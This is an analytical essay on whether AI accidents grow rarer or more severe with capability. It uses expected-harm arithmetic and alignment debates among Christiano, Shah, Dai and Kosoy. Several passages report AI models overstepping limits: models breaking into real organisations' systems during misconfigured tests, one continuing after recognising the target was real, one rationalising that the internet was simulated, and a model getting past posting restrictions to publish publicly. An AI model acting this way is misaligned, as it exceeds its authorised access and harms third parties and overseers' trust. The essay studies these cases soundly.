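# Whether AI mistakes become rarer or more consequential as capability grows

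## What counts as a mistake and how its harm is measured

Here, an AI accident is harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes while trying to do what people want. Examples include a medical assistant recommending the wrong dose and an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) deleting the wrong database. The definition excludes harm from a weapon that someone aims at an enemy and harm from a system pursuing its own aims. Researchers disagree about how accidental harm will change as systems grow more capable. Some expect very capable systems to err so rarely that little accident risk remains. Others expect more power and autonomy to make each remaining error worse and to bring new kinds of errors. Much of the disagreement is about quantities, and the two sides often have different quantities in mind.

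### Trying to help and getting it wrong

The usual starting point is *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), a post in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment".

Christiano would call a human assistant aligned if they try as hard as possible to do what their employer wants, even though they can still make mistakes. The assistant could misread an instruction, know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or foresee the side effect but not realise that the employer would mind. They could even build an unaligned AI by accident while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because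 Christiano uses "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability.

Christiano illustrates the gap with a system that goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned behaviour because the system was trying to get what the operator wanted and had a false belief about what that was. The system could have asked, but questions are a nuisance, so it has to guess how much the purchase matters and how sure it already is, and it can get that guess wrong too.

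Christiano himself calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine-learning system to intend something. He argues that the intention can't be inferred from the objective that training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not try to maximise it. He also left errors out of the definition partly because he thought them much less urgent. That judgement about priorities needs its own argument, because excluding errors from "alignment" does not make them less dangerous.

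### What the system knew

Google DeepMind later made a similar distinction, but based it on what the system knows, where Christiano had used motive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks from advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A mistake is a harmful action by a system that did not know the action would cause harm its developers or users did not intend. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, and it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. The harm must also follow from a fairly short series of outputs, which excludes harms that build up slowly among many people and systems.

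The power-grid failure would not count as a mistake if the agent had the maintenance record and an instruction to keep the load on that line below a limit, but exceeded the limit anyway to meet a delivery target. The blackout would be the same, but more information would not have prevented it. Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment, because the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real but milder overreach, in which a model told to post its results only to Slack met conflicting directions in a public benchmark and got past its restrictions to publish there.

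This scheme depends heavily on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system counts as knowing whatever is present in the system or its training, even if it cannot put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the information. If a system makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the system about the funeral, that is a mistake, because the cause lies in the surroundings. A lending model that rejects more applicants from a minority group because some part of the model responds to their group is misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a wish to discriminate.

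So the two definitions can classify the same system differently. A system that sincerely tries to help but has a false belief from its training would probably still be aligned by Christiano's definition. Shah and colleagues explicitly count it as misaligned if training taught it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly still, as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, whatever the system knew. Anyone who claims that little accident risk will remain "once alignment is solved" needs to define alignment, because the more failures the term covers, the fewer are left to count as accidents.

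It can be hard to tell whether a real incident was a mistake. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as simulated. If the models believed this, their errors were honest. Anthropic withdrew that description in its later alignment assessment of the incidents (2026). It now thinks that the models' reasoning favoured conclusions that let them continue the task, and that it inferred too much about their beliefs from what they wrote. When researchers reran the worst incident with clearer signs that the targets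 were real, the model mostly kept going until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls this recklessness, which is hard to classify because it falls between not knowing and not caring. Whether it counts as a mistake or as misalignment affects how to fix it. Better information should fix a mistake, while fixing misalignment requires changing how the model weighs the information it already has.

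Fault can also lie outside the system. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts unintentional harm by where the failure starts. An agent may misinterpret its goal, an operator may configure it badly or give it too wide a remit, or planted text may redirect the agent. Planted text is an attack, so it belongs more to computer security than to honest error.

Serious mistakes usually require some competence as well as some incompetence. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates the dangers of highly competent systems from those of incompetent ones, but the grid agent's mistake involves both. The agent has to be good enough for somebody to put it in charge of a grid, and it also has to be missing the one fact that mattered.

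### Bad decisions and bad luck

A harmful outcome does not prove a bad decision. Suppose the grid agent has the maintenance record and correctly puts the chance that the line fails tonight at 1 in 10,000. Shutting the line down would certainly cut power to a hospital. The agent keeps the line running, and it fails. That was still the right decision, given what anyone could have known. Now suppose the records pointed to a 1 in 5 chance of failure, and the agent misread them and kept the line running. That decision was bad even if the line happened to hold and no harm was logged.

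People have trouble separating the quality of a decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings, but they still rated the thinking as better when things had gone well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the experiments with 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original, and found the same bias. There is little reason to expect people to show less of this bias when they judge an AI's decisions.

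When the line fails, the harm counts as a mistake in either case, since the agent did not know the line would fail. The remedies differ, because a better agent would have read the records correctly, but no agent with the same information could have known that this was the one night in 10,000. A single failure is rarely enough to tell the two cases apart, but a long record can be. If an agent estimates a 1% chance of failure for each of 10,000 decisions, about 100 should fail. If 400 do, the agent is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right.

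### Expected harm

Comparing a clumsy system that does very little with a careful one that does a great deal takes a single quantity, and the natural candidate is expected harm:

**expected harm = exposure × error rate × average severity**

Exposure is the number of consequential actions a system takes. The error rate here is the probability of a harmful mistake per action. Severity is the size of the harm when a mistake occurs, measured in money, injuries or lives.

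In a hypothetical case, an early system takes one million actions a year and makes a harmful mistake in 1 of every 1,000, or 1,000 mistakes in total. Its successor is a hundred times more reliable, with 1 harmful mistake in every 100,000 actions, but people use it for one billion actions a year, so it makes 10,000 mistakes. If the average mistake does the same amount of harm, expected harm is ten times higher even though each action is far safer.

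For total expected harm to fall, the error rate has to drop by a larger factor than the growth in exposure multiplied by the growth in average severity. With N for exposure, p for the error rate and s for average severity, and with 1 and 2 marking the old system and the new:

**p₁ / p₂ > (N₂ / N₁) × (s₂ / s₁)**

Exposure grew a thousandfold in the example, so for total harm to fall at constant severity, the error rate had to drop below 1 in a million. If the average mistake also became three times as harmful, the rate had to drop below 1 in 3 million. At its rate of 1 in 100,000, the successor would still cause less total harm if its average mistake did less than a tenth as much damage as its predecessor's.

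This arithmetic does not by itself support pessimism. Had exposure grown only tenfold, the same gain in reliability would have cut expected harm by nine tenths. AI accidents can also increase while total accidents fall. If the successor's billion actions replace work in which people made one equally harmful mistake in every 10,000 actions, mistakes fall from 100,000 to 10,000.

Average severity, though, can rise without any particular mistake getting worse, because it counts only the mistakes that happen. For example, a model might make 1,000 mistakes, of which 990 cost $10 each and 10 cost $10,000 each, for a total of $109,900. A better model with the same workload might avoid 980 of the cheap mistakes and none of the expensive ones. The number of mistakes would fall by 98%, but total harm would fall by only 9%, and the average cost of a mistake would rise from about $110 to about $5,000.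 Whether capability removes expensive mistakes as readily as cheap ones therefore matters at least as much as the overall error rate.

### When a few losses make up most of the harm

An average also doesn't show whether harm is spread evenly or concentrated in a few mistakes. Suppose systems A and B each make 10,000 mistakes that cost $10 million in total, an average of $1,000 per mistake. Each of A's mistakes costs $1,000, while 9,999 of B's cost $100 each and one costs just over $9 million. An auditor who examines 100 of B's mistakes at random has a 99% chance of missing the largest one, and would then estimate the average at $100, a tenth of the true figure.

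Losses like B's have what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore when adding up the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. When α is 1.1, half of all losses are below about 1.9 times m, but the mean is 11 times m, and the worst 1% of losses account for about two thirds of the harm. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and the running average never stabilizes, no matter how many losses are recorded.

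Whether harms from AI mistakes follow a curve of this kind is an empirical question, but a short run of small losses cannot answer it, because a heavy-tailed process usually starts with such a run. Expected harm also treats a million losses of $1,000 as equal to a single loss of $1 billion. A large insurer might accept that, but a town that the single loss would wipe out has good reason not to.

### Rarer per action, per task or in total

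"Mistakes are getting rarer" can refer to the rate per action, the rate per task or the total count, and one of these can fall while another rises. If each of the n actions in a task goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of at least one mistake in the task is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the early system in the invented example did jobs of 10 actions each, and people give its successor jobs of 2,000.

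| | Early system | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Tasks | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Mistakes per action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tasks with at least one mistake | about 1% | about 2% |
| Mistakes in total | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The developer can truthfully advertise a hundredfold improvement even though customers are right that jobs go wrong twice as often. If tasks had taken 100 actions each, the successor's rate per task would have been about 0.1% and the customers would have been happy, but the total would still have been 10,000.

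Published figures need the same care. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found four, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the wider scan included many transcripts with no opportunity for this sort of harm, not because the models had become that much safer. The first stage of that scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

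*Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of how helpful agents behave when they run into errors in their environment, uses yet another denominator. It reports harmful or unsafe "meltdown" behaviours in 164 of 208 combinations of model, supporting software and type of behaviour, or 78.8%. This suggests the problem is alarmingly widespread, but it doesn't measure how often a given task goes wrong.

There are three views about how these quantities will change. The first is that capable, well-intentioned systems will rarely cause serious harm. Shah and colleagues take a similar position, ranking mistakes well below misuse and misalignment as a source of severe harm. The second is that mistakes can become more severe as systems grow more powerful, even as they become rarer. The third is that the outcome depends on how much authority people give these systems, since people who come to trust a system may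 let it do more, which gives its mistakes more room to cause harm.

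## The view that capable, well-intentioned systems will rarely cause serious harm

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, gave an early version of this view in a 2018 comment on Christiano's post about alignment. He accepted that a system trying to do what people want could make mistakes, but thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He wrote that incompetence "probably leads to small problems, not big ones".

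### Motivation before competence

Shah compared two ways of dividing the work of building a safe AI. In the more familiar one, researchers first define the behaviour they want, often as a formula that scores every possible outcome, and then build a system that gets the highest score. In the one he preferred, they first build a system that tries to help and then make it competent enough to succeed.

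Shah thought the first approach was fragile because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. If a company scores a support agent by how many complaints it closes, a weak agent may just work through the queue a little faster, while a stronger one may discover that it can close complaints without reading them, so extra ability makes the service worse. Under the second approach, an agent that is trying to help customers but isn't very good at it will misunderstand some complaints, and extra ability should make it better. Shah expected safety to degrade "more slowly and smoothly" in this case.

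He also pointed out that people can already sincerely try to help someone, whereas it is hard to imagine anyone working out the best possible behaviour for another person's goals, let alone carrying it out. He hoped that slightly flawed motives might not matter much either, since a system that mostly wants to help should also want people to correct it, though he said this depends on what "slightly" means.

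These are good reasons to work on motivation first, but they are weaker support for the claim that incompetence will cause little harm. Shah wrote as if he had argued for that claim, but he had mostly just stated it. Surgeons and pilots usually mean well, and their mistakes can kill people. The view needs some reason why good intentions would make serious mistakes rarer.

Later in the discussion, Shah said a well-motivated system should realise that it doesn't fully understand what people want, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it does. He compared it to an employee, who usually has a sense of which decisions need a manager's approval.

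### When a helpful system would ask

A small model shows how much this could achieve. Let p be the chance of a harmful error if the system acts alone, and q the chance if it asks a person first. L is the loss if the error happens, and c is the cost of asking, including any delay. Acting alone has an expected cost of pL, and asking has an expected cost of qL + c. A system that wants to keep the total low should therefore ask when

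**(p − q)L > c**

Suppose an agent is about to delete an old customer database. There is a 2% chance that somebody still needs it, in which case the company loses $1 million. Asking an engineer costs $50 and cuts the chance of error to 0.1%. Asking saves an expected $19,000, so the agent asks. If the loss were only $1,000, asking would save an expected $19, less than the $50 cost, so the agent would delete the database without asking.

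An agent with accurate estimates risks small errors itself and refers decisions that risk large ones to someone else. It acts alone only when p, its own chance of error, is no more than q + c/L, where q is the chance of error if it refers the decision, c is the cost of asking, and L is the loss from an error. If asking costs $50 and an error would lose $1 million, acting alone can add at most 1 in 20,000 to the chance of error. If an error would lose $1 billion, acting alone can add at most 1 in 20 million.

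So if asking takes little effort and people can answer well, a serious error that the agent didn't ask about is either very bad luck or the result of misjudging p, q or L. The agent could honestly misjudge any of the three. It might be almost certain that nobody uses the database, and so underestimate p. It might assume that the engineer knows no more than it does, when she remembers that the billing team still needs the data. Or it might count on a backup to reduce the loss to $500, when the backup failed last month.

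The false belief that causes an error can also keep the agent from seeing a reason to ask. An agent that wrongly believes a backup exists has no reason to mention it. Asking prevents the errors the agent suspects, so the serious errors that remain are mostly those where it is confident and wrong. The argument therefore depends on good calibration, which researchers can measure, and calibration matters most in unusual cases where a lot is at stake.

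Asking also has to stay cheap. If the delay would stop a production line and cost $20,000, the same agent with the same accurate estimates should delete the database without asking, even though doing so loses $1 million in 1 case out of 50.

In a later exchange, another researcher worried that a well-intentioned system could mistakenly carry out a sophisticated plan with catastrophic results for the user. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be "quite surprising", especially if developers had trained the system to accept correction. He argued that if the system could predict that the user would object to an irreversible step and took it anyway, it would be hard to call it intent aligned. The other researcher replied that the system might fail to predict the objection, for example because it had come to believe that it was in a simulation where the user would have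 said yes. Shah doubted that early systems would accept such a hypothesis. A more ordinary false belief could have the same effect.

### What counts as irreversible

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how a system could tell which actions are irreversible before it knows what people value. Nobody can undo every consequence of an action, so people call an action reversible if they can restore what they cared about. A new pane does that for a broken window, but a new sheet of paper doesn't do it for a burnt family photograph. In the model's terms, Dai's point is that L depends on values the system may not have learned.

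He thought caution could work if the system was only slightly unsure about those values, since it could avoid anything that would be irreversible under some plausible version of them. If it was very unsure, almost every action would count as irreversible. His example was a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks that reducing suffering is what matters. Such a person might feel obliged to spend everything they have on preventing space colonisation, and would then regard money spent on anything else as irreversibly lost.

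Shah replied that he had meant a looser standard, under which the system should avoid actions that "seem crazy from a human perspective" and mostly leave the status quo in place. It would need to predict reasonably well which actions people would want to approve beforehand, but it wouldn't need a perfect definition of "irreversible".

This seems a good answer for familiar actions. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people regret, and an agent doesn't need a theory of value to predict that people would want it to check before deleting a company's records. The answer is weaker where people have no settled reaction to predict, as with a new technology. Shah himself said he didn't know how to deal with future events that have no parallel in the past.

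Another participant in the discussion suggested measuring impact without knowing people's values. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, even randomly chosen ones. Burning down a workshop would incur a larger penalty than moving a chair because it affects many more possible goals. He reported unpublished experiments in which random goals were enough to produce the cautious behaviour he wanted. He accepted that the method could miss some subtle losses of value but expected them to be negligible.

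Dai also doubted that asking a human would reliably help. He compared the human to a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. A far more capable system could unintentionally mislead such a person by asking them to judge arbitrary plans. It would have to break each plan into smaller questions that the person could safely answer. If it did that badly, their approval would mean little, and q in the model would be almost as high as p.

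Shah responded by proposing to let the system's range of actions grow gradually, with people answering cautiously and deliberating for a long time about anything with a large impact. This would help if people have time to go slowly. Dai asked what would happen when cautious systems had to compete with less cautious ones, and Shah agreed that competition would make the problem harder.

Dai and Christiano disagreed widely about the size of the risk, though both gave only rough personal judgements. Dai feared that well-motivated AI could corrupt human values, for example by giving people power faster than they could learn to handle it, or by sincerely offering them moral arguments that were persuasive but wrong. He thought this was about as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as badly motivated AI, and he put both risks above 20% if superhuman AI arrived soon. Christiano agreed that the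 problem was real but guessed that work on it would be about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

### Errors with no adversary behind them

By 2025, Shah's argument relied less on the system's own judgement and more on the safeguards around it. Shah and colleagues argue that because mistakes involve no adversary, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.

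To see why an adversary matters, suppose a chemical plant has 10,000 possible operating states and its safety system fails to cover 3 of them. An error that puts the plant into a random state will land in one of these gaps 3 times in 10,000. A saboteur who knows the plant will find one every time. Each gap the engineers close makes accidents rarer, but the saboteur will move on to another until they have closed all three.

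Shah and colleagues add that places expecting attacks already have defences that should also stop accidents, and that industries mainly worried about accidents have their own precautions. They conclude that it is "relatively implausible" for a mistake by itself to cause severe harm. This is why they rank mistakes so low and, after a short list of safeguards, leave them out of the rest of the paper.

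"Severe" means bad enough to significantly harm humanity. The paper acknowledges that human mistakes rarely cause severe harm partly because that is such a high bar. An accident that killed thousands of people could fall short of it, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect terrible accidents. The paper also ranks mistakes below misalignment while misalignment is still unsolved, and this relative ranking gives little indication of how much risk would remain once misalignment is solved.

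Mistakes also probably don't behave like random errors. Dai pointed out in 2018 that a system looking for ways to improve people's lives could in effect be searching for inputs that fool human judgement. Such a search can also fool the system's own judgement. If it compares 10,000 plans and picks the one it rates highest, it will tend to pick a plan that it has overrated. Even without hostile intent, a search like this can find the gap in a safety system almost as well as a saboteur would.

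Defences that mainly keep outside attackers out may not help much either, since an AI agent with valid credentials is already inside. The paper does propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case it is misaligned. Those controls would also catch many unintentional errors, as long as developers keep them in place once they trust the system's intentions.

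Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. One is research that produces a harmful technology before anyone understands the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Scientists have warned about it, but without that warning an AI system might have developed it in good faith. In the ask-or-act model, the system would badly underestimate L, and asking wouldn't help if the reviewers knew no more than it did. The other exception is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition can push people to deploy a system despite the risks. Here the problem may be c, because stopping to ask could mean losing the battle.

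They also expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow significantly as AI systems act more on the world, partly because a system can lack context that a person would have. Medical staff often share important information by word of mouth, so a system that has only the digital records may make a poor decision. An agent that handles one small part of a larger job may lack information about the purpose of the whole job. Greater intelligence helps only if the agent can work out that something is missing and whom to ask.

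### Whether human error is a fair guide

The best-supported part of the DeepMind argument is its comparison with human mistakes. People have run power grids, airlines and chemical plants for decades, and none of their errors has significantly harmed humanity as a whole. But this record is short for a claim about very rare disasters. If technology powerful enough to cause such a disaster has existed for 80 years, and the risk was 1% a year, there would still be about a 45% chance of having seen none.

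Speed makes the record harder to apply. A clerk who misunderstands a rule and makes one decision an hour will get 8 wrong in a working day, while an agent that misunderstands the same rule and makes one decision a second will get 86,400 wrong in 24 hours. Much ordinary safety practice assumes that somebody has time to notice a problem before it spreads far. Copying has a similar effect, because a thousand clerks seldom all misread a rule in the same way, but a thousand copies of one model may well do so.

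Copying has advantages too. Developers can test one copy far more thoroughly than any employer could test a clerk, and a single correction can reach every copy the same day. Whether the faster spread of errors outweighs the faster spread of corrections depends on how quickly somebody notices the errors. Experience with human workers can't settle this, because so few of them have been both fast and identical. According to a footnote about capability in the paper, running human-level abilities at much larger scale and speed could by itself produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. If so, it could also produce accidents qualitatively beyond those people cause.

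The paper covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves novel risks from superintelligence to future work. Samuel Albanie, one of its authors, explained in episode 45 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that the comparison is with people who already have the relevant skill, so a system's writing would be compared with that of fluent, literate adults. He also thought it highly likely that the team would revise its plan within about five years.

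Within that range, the approach relies on abilities growing fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research, so that each system gives some warning about the next. Shah and colleagues accept that a single jump from current chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete would very likely bring a major unforeseen problem.

### Whether mistakes vanish at extreme capability

A stronger version of the optimistic view covers superintelligent systems, which the DeepMind paper leaves out. In an online discussion of whether a superintelligence would make mistakes, one commenter argued that mistakes would "almost completely disappear" above some extreme level of intelligence, because good simulations would replace trial and error.

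The argument is that a simulation can be fitted with little data because it applies the same few rules to every molecule, whereas a statistical model that described a million molecules separately would have millions of numbers to estimate. The simulation should also work in conditions that nobody has observed. The system could then use its simulation of atoms to build one of molecules that needs less computation, and continue through cells and people up to the whole world. It could try a plan many times in simulation and act only when the plan kept working, which would drive p towards zero.

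The point about shared rules is sound, and it is one reason engineers can learn so much about a bridge before they build it. But a system can't work out the current state of the world from the rules alone. Even with a perfect theory of electricity, DeepMind's imaginary grid agent could not have deduced that one particular line needed maintenance. Each simpler simulation also leaves out detail from the one below it, and a detail that doesn't affect a cell might affect an election. The commenter does say that the argument assumes the real world has the same shape as the simulation.

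As the one exception, the commenter says that a system can't safely simulate a superintelligence smarter than itself, because running the simulation would amount to building it. The commenter suggests that the system wait. If the universe may last a trillion years, building a successor 1,000 years later makes almost no difference, and the system can use the time to make sure the successor is safe. But a system might not wait if it expected a competitor to build the successor first.

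Even if this is right, it applies only above that extreme level. The commenter thinks the first AI with general human-level abilities may be "a good engineer but bad strategist", and agrees that a smart but unwise superintelligence would be dangerous.

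## The view that greater power makes the remaining mistakes worse

People who take the opposing view mostly accept that a better system gets any particular task wrong less often, but they worry because it is also given harder tasks and its actions have larger effects. A program that runs the signals across a whole rail network may make fewer mistakes than one that suggests train times, but one of its mistakes could cause a crash, while a wrong train time can at worst make somebody late.

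### Why capable systems would still fail

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post from January 2025, gives three reasons to expect errors at every level of ability. One is that learners acquire new abilities by failing. A trainee surgeon's first stitches come loose, and a model learning to program writes a lot of code that doesn't run. These failures are harmless on a practice dummy or in an isolated computer. But some tasks, such as running a national vaccination campaign, are hard to practice realistically, and some decisions allow no practice at all.

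The post also argues that there is always a harder task. Suppose the chance that a system fails at a task is 1/(1 + e^(a − d)), where a is the system's ability and d is the task's difficulty. When ability exceeds difficulty by 3 points, the system fails about 5% of the time. If its ability rises by 5 points, it fails at the same task only about once in 3,000 attempts. But if its owners give it tasks that are 5 points harder, it fails about 5% of the time again. If each extra point of difficulty also doubles the harm a failure does, the average failure is now 32 times as harmful.

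The remaining reason is that generalisation, a system's ability to apply what it learned in training to new situations, has limits. Chess engines that would beat any human still misjudge some positions that people read correctly. A powerful system may also create situations unlike anything in its training. For example, if it designs a new kind of financial product, it has no record of how people behave once they can buy it.

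These reasons make it likely that even a superintelligent system would fail at something, but it might not fail where failure matters, since most of its failures could occur in simulations or on tasks where errors do little harm. The pessimistic case also assumes that people will rely on systems for important work before those systems can do it dependably.

### The incompetence gap

The post defines the "incompetence gap" as the difference between what a system attempts and what it does reliably. An accounting agent might file ordinary tax returns almost perfectly but also take on restructurings of multinational companies, which fall in the gap because it gets them right only nine times in ten.

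One reason to use a system there anyway is profit. Suppose a company gains $100,000 each time the agent succeeds and loses $500,000 each time it fails. At a 90% success rate, the company makes an average of $40,000 per task, while a rival that waits for 99.9% reliability makes nothing in the meantime. If each failure also costs outsiders $1 million, the average task causes a net loss of $60,000, but the company still makes its $40,000 because it doesn't bear the outsiders' losses.

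People may also not know where the gap is. Someone who has watched the agent file routine returns for a year without an error may assume it can handle the restructuring, especially as the document it produces is equally polished. Qualifications and experience give a rough idea of where a human employee's competence ends, but an AI system's strengths often don't match a person's, and each new version can change where its competence ends.

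None of this requires superhuman AI, since any system can attempt more than it can do well. A system that could accurately assess its own limits could narrow that gap by declining tasks or asking for help, as in Shah's picture of a cautious assistant. But that doesn't help if its owners know the odds of failure and tell it to go ahead.

### Judgement has to keep up with influence

A related argument is that a system needs better judgement as it gains influence. Judgement here means the ability to foresee what achieving a goal would lead to and whether that would be good, as distinct from the ability to achieve it. A child who is good at getting biscuits may eat the whole jar, sincerely believing that this is in their interest, because they don't foresee the stomach ache. A system with the same weakness might help design a social network that a billion people use before anyone understands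 its effect on them.

If a decision affects 1,000 times as many people in the same way, the chance of getting it wrong has to fall a thousandfold to keep expected harm constant. Judgement might not improve that fast. Developers can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests, which makes programming relatively easy to train, but they may have to wait ten years to learn whether a housing policy was wise. If AI systems take over AI research, they could rapidly improve the abilities they can measure while judgement improves more slowly.

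Planning and foreseeing consequences overlap, though, because long plans depend on good predictions. Developers can also train a system on thousands of forecasting questions that resolve within weeks. An excellent planner therefore seems unlikely to be bad at foreseeing consequences in general. It seems more likely to have a narrower weakness, perhaps in predicting effects that take years to appear or that nobody measures.

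Better judgement might not be enough either. Skiers knowingly accept a slightly higher chance of dying. An AI system that aims to help people flourish could similarly accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe because the benefits seem worth it. That might be defensible once, but a system that took 1,000 such independent gambles would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. A system that judged gambles only by their average outcome could even stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

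There is already some evidence that a false belief is more dangerous in a system that can do more. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes breaches during its misconfigured tests, which involved three models and three real organisations. All three models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise, a mistake that would have done no harm in a model that couldn't break into anything. An internal research model later worked out that its target was real and stopped, so its case is the clearest mistake, although Anthropic would have wanted it to stop sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which could be an honest error about what it was allowed to do, but it is hard to call its decision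 to continue in the other two a mistake. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. That was a mistake if the belief was sincere, which Anthropic's later finding about self-serving reasoning puts in doubt. The newest of the three models behaved best, which is mild evidence for the optimists, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

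### Good plans built on false beliefs

Shah expects incompetence to lead to small problems. This fits clumsy systems best, because their actions tend to fail or get noticed. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for learning systems, asked him about sophisticated but catastrophic plans. A system that plans very well from a badly mistaken picture of the world is dangerous because its plan will probably work.

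Kosoy's main example was a system that comes to believe it is in a simulation. Suppose a helpful system, Alpha, considers the possibility that a malicious superintelligence, Beta, is simulating everything Alpha observes. Kosoy calls this an "acausal attack" because Beta doesn't need any physical contact with Alpha's world. Alpha only has to conclude that Beta probably exists and is running such simulations. If Alpha becomes convinced, it may take a drastic step in the real world because the user would have approved of it inside the simulation. Kosoy added that even if Alpha consulted the user first, a user who had been manipulated might say yes.

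Shah doubted that early systems would accept such a hypothesis and saw no argument that this failure was more likely than a system pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if the harm is extreme and a solution would take a long time to find.

Kosoy proposed restricting the hypotheses that a system starts with. Under every hypothesis, some actions would have to be safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user certain limited questions. No hypothesis could then lead the system to act without asking. Shah asked why developers couldn't give a well-intentioned system the same restriction. Kosoy agreed that they could, but said that the safety would then come entirely from the restriction. This seems right as far as it goes. If good intentions are safe only when combined with sound beliefs, developers need some separate way to make the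 beliefs sound.

Shah used a puzzle to defend working on intentions first. A coin will be flipped 21 times, and someone has to say whether heads came up more often than tails. They can build a simple machine that has a 1% chance of misreading each flip, or try to build a perfect machine that has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. The simple machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, while trying to build the perfect one leads to the right answer 75% of the time, counting lucky guesses when it isn't ready.

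The simple machine does better because one misread flip rarely changes the answer. If a single misread flip were fatal, the machine would fail 19% of the time over 21 flips, which is still better than the perfect machine's 50%. Over 70 flips, it would fail slightly more than half the time. So Shah's comparison works well if people can recover from most errors or if a system makes few decisions that could be fatal, but less well if a system makes such decisions every day for years.

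Kosoy also gave a more ordinary example, involving systems that try to work out what a person wants from what they do. If such a system assumed that people always choose what they want, it might conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to go on smoking, and arrange a regular supply of cigarettes. Kosoy asked where being wrong about what someone wants ends and pursuing something else begins. Shah said that the system she described wouldn't count as intent aligned, though he acknowledged that the boundary was fuzzy.

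The simulation argument applies only to systems capable enough to take such a hypothesis seriously and act on it at scale. The smoking example requires only a wrong assumption about people, which a simple recommendation program can make today. A more powerful system would act on that assumption more thoroughly.

### Helpful systems that change what people want

Wei Dai worried that AI mistakes could corrupt the values of the people who would have to notice them. Machine-learning models often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and on inputs chosen to fool them. Dai saw no reason to think human values were different. People formed their values in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, and a helpful AI system could put them in circumstances far outside that range.

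It might do this by giving people what they ask for. Someone who wants better entertainment could get a game or a social network so well designed that it is irresistible to some part of their motivation. Someone who asks for help with a moral question could get one of the persuasive but wrong arguments that Dai feared. If they accept it, they may thank the system and rate its answer highly. Nobody would log an error, and developers who trained later models on such ratings would teach them to do the same.

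In reply, Shah said the problem wasn't specific to AI, since any technology that made people smarter would raise it too. Dai disagreed because he expected smarter people to make moral and philosophical progress about as fast as technological progress, whereas AI might speed up technological progress much more than the other two.

Shah also thought the solutions would mostly have to be social. An operator who doesn't care whether their values are being corrupted is unlikely to choose an AI that protects them against it. Dai thought there was technical work to do as well. He suggested building systems that are at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones, so that a user could ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether an argument was sound or just persuasive.

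Christiano thought that people who cared about the problem could already do a lot about it, provided that their AI systems had good intentions. In an extreme case, a person could reflect in isolation for as long as they liked while AI systems managed their affairs, and take control of their resources only when they felt ready. He thought the bigger obstacle was that most people don't care how their values change. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because, as Dai pointed out, the designers of AI systems have more influence over how people's values change if people pay little attention to it.

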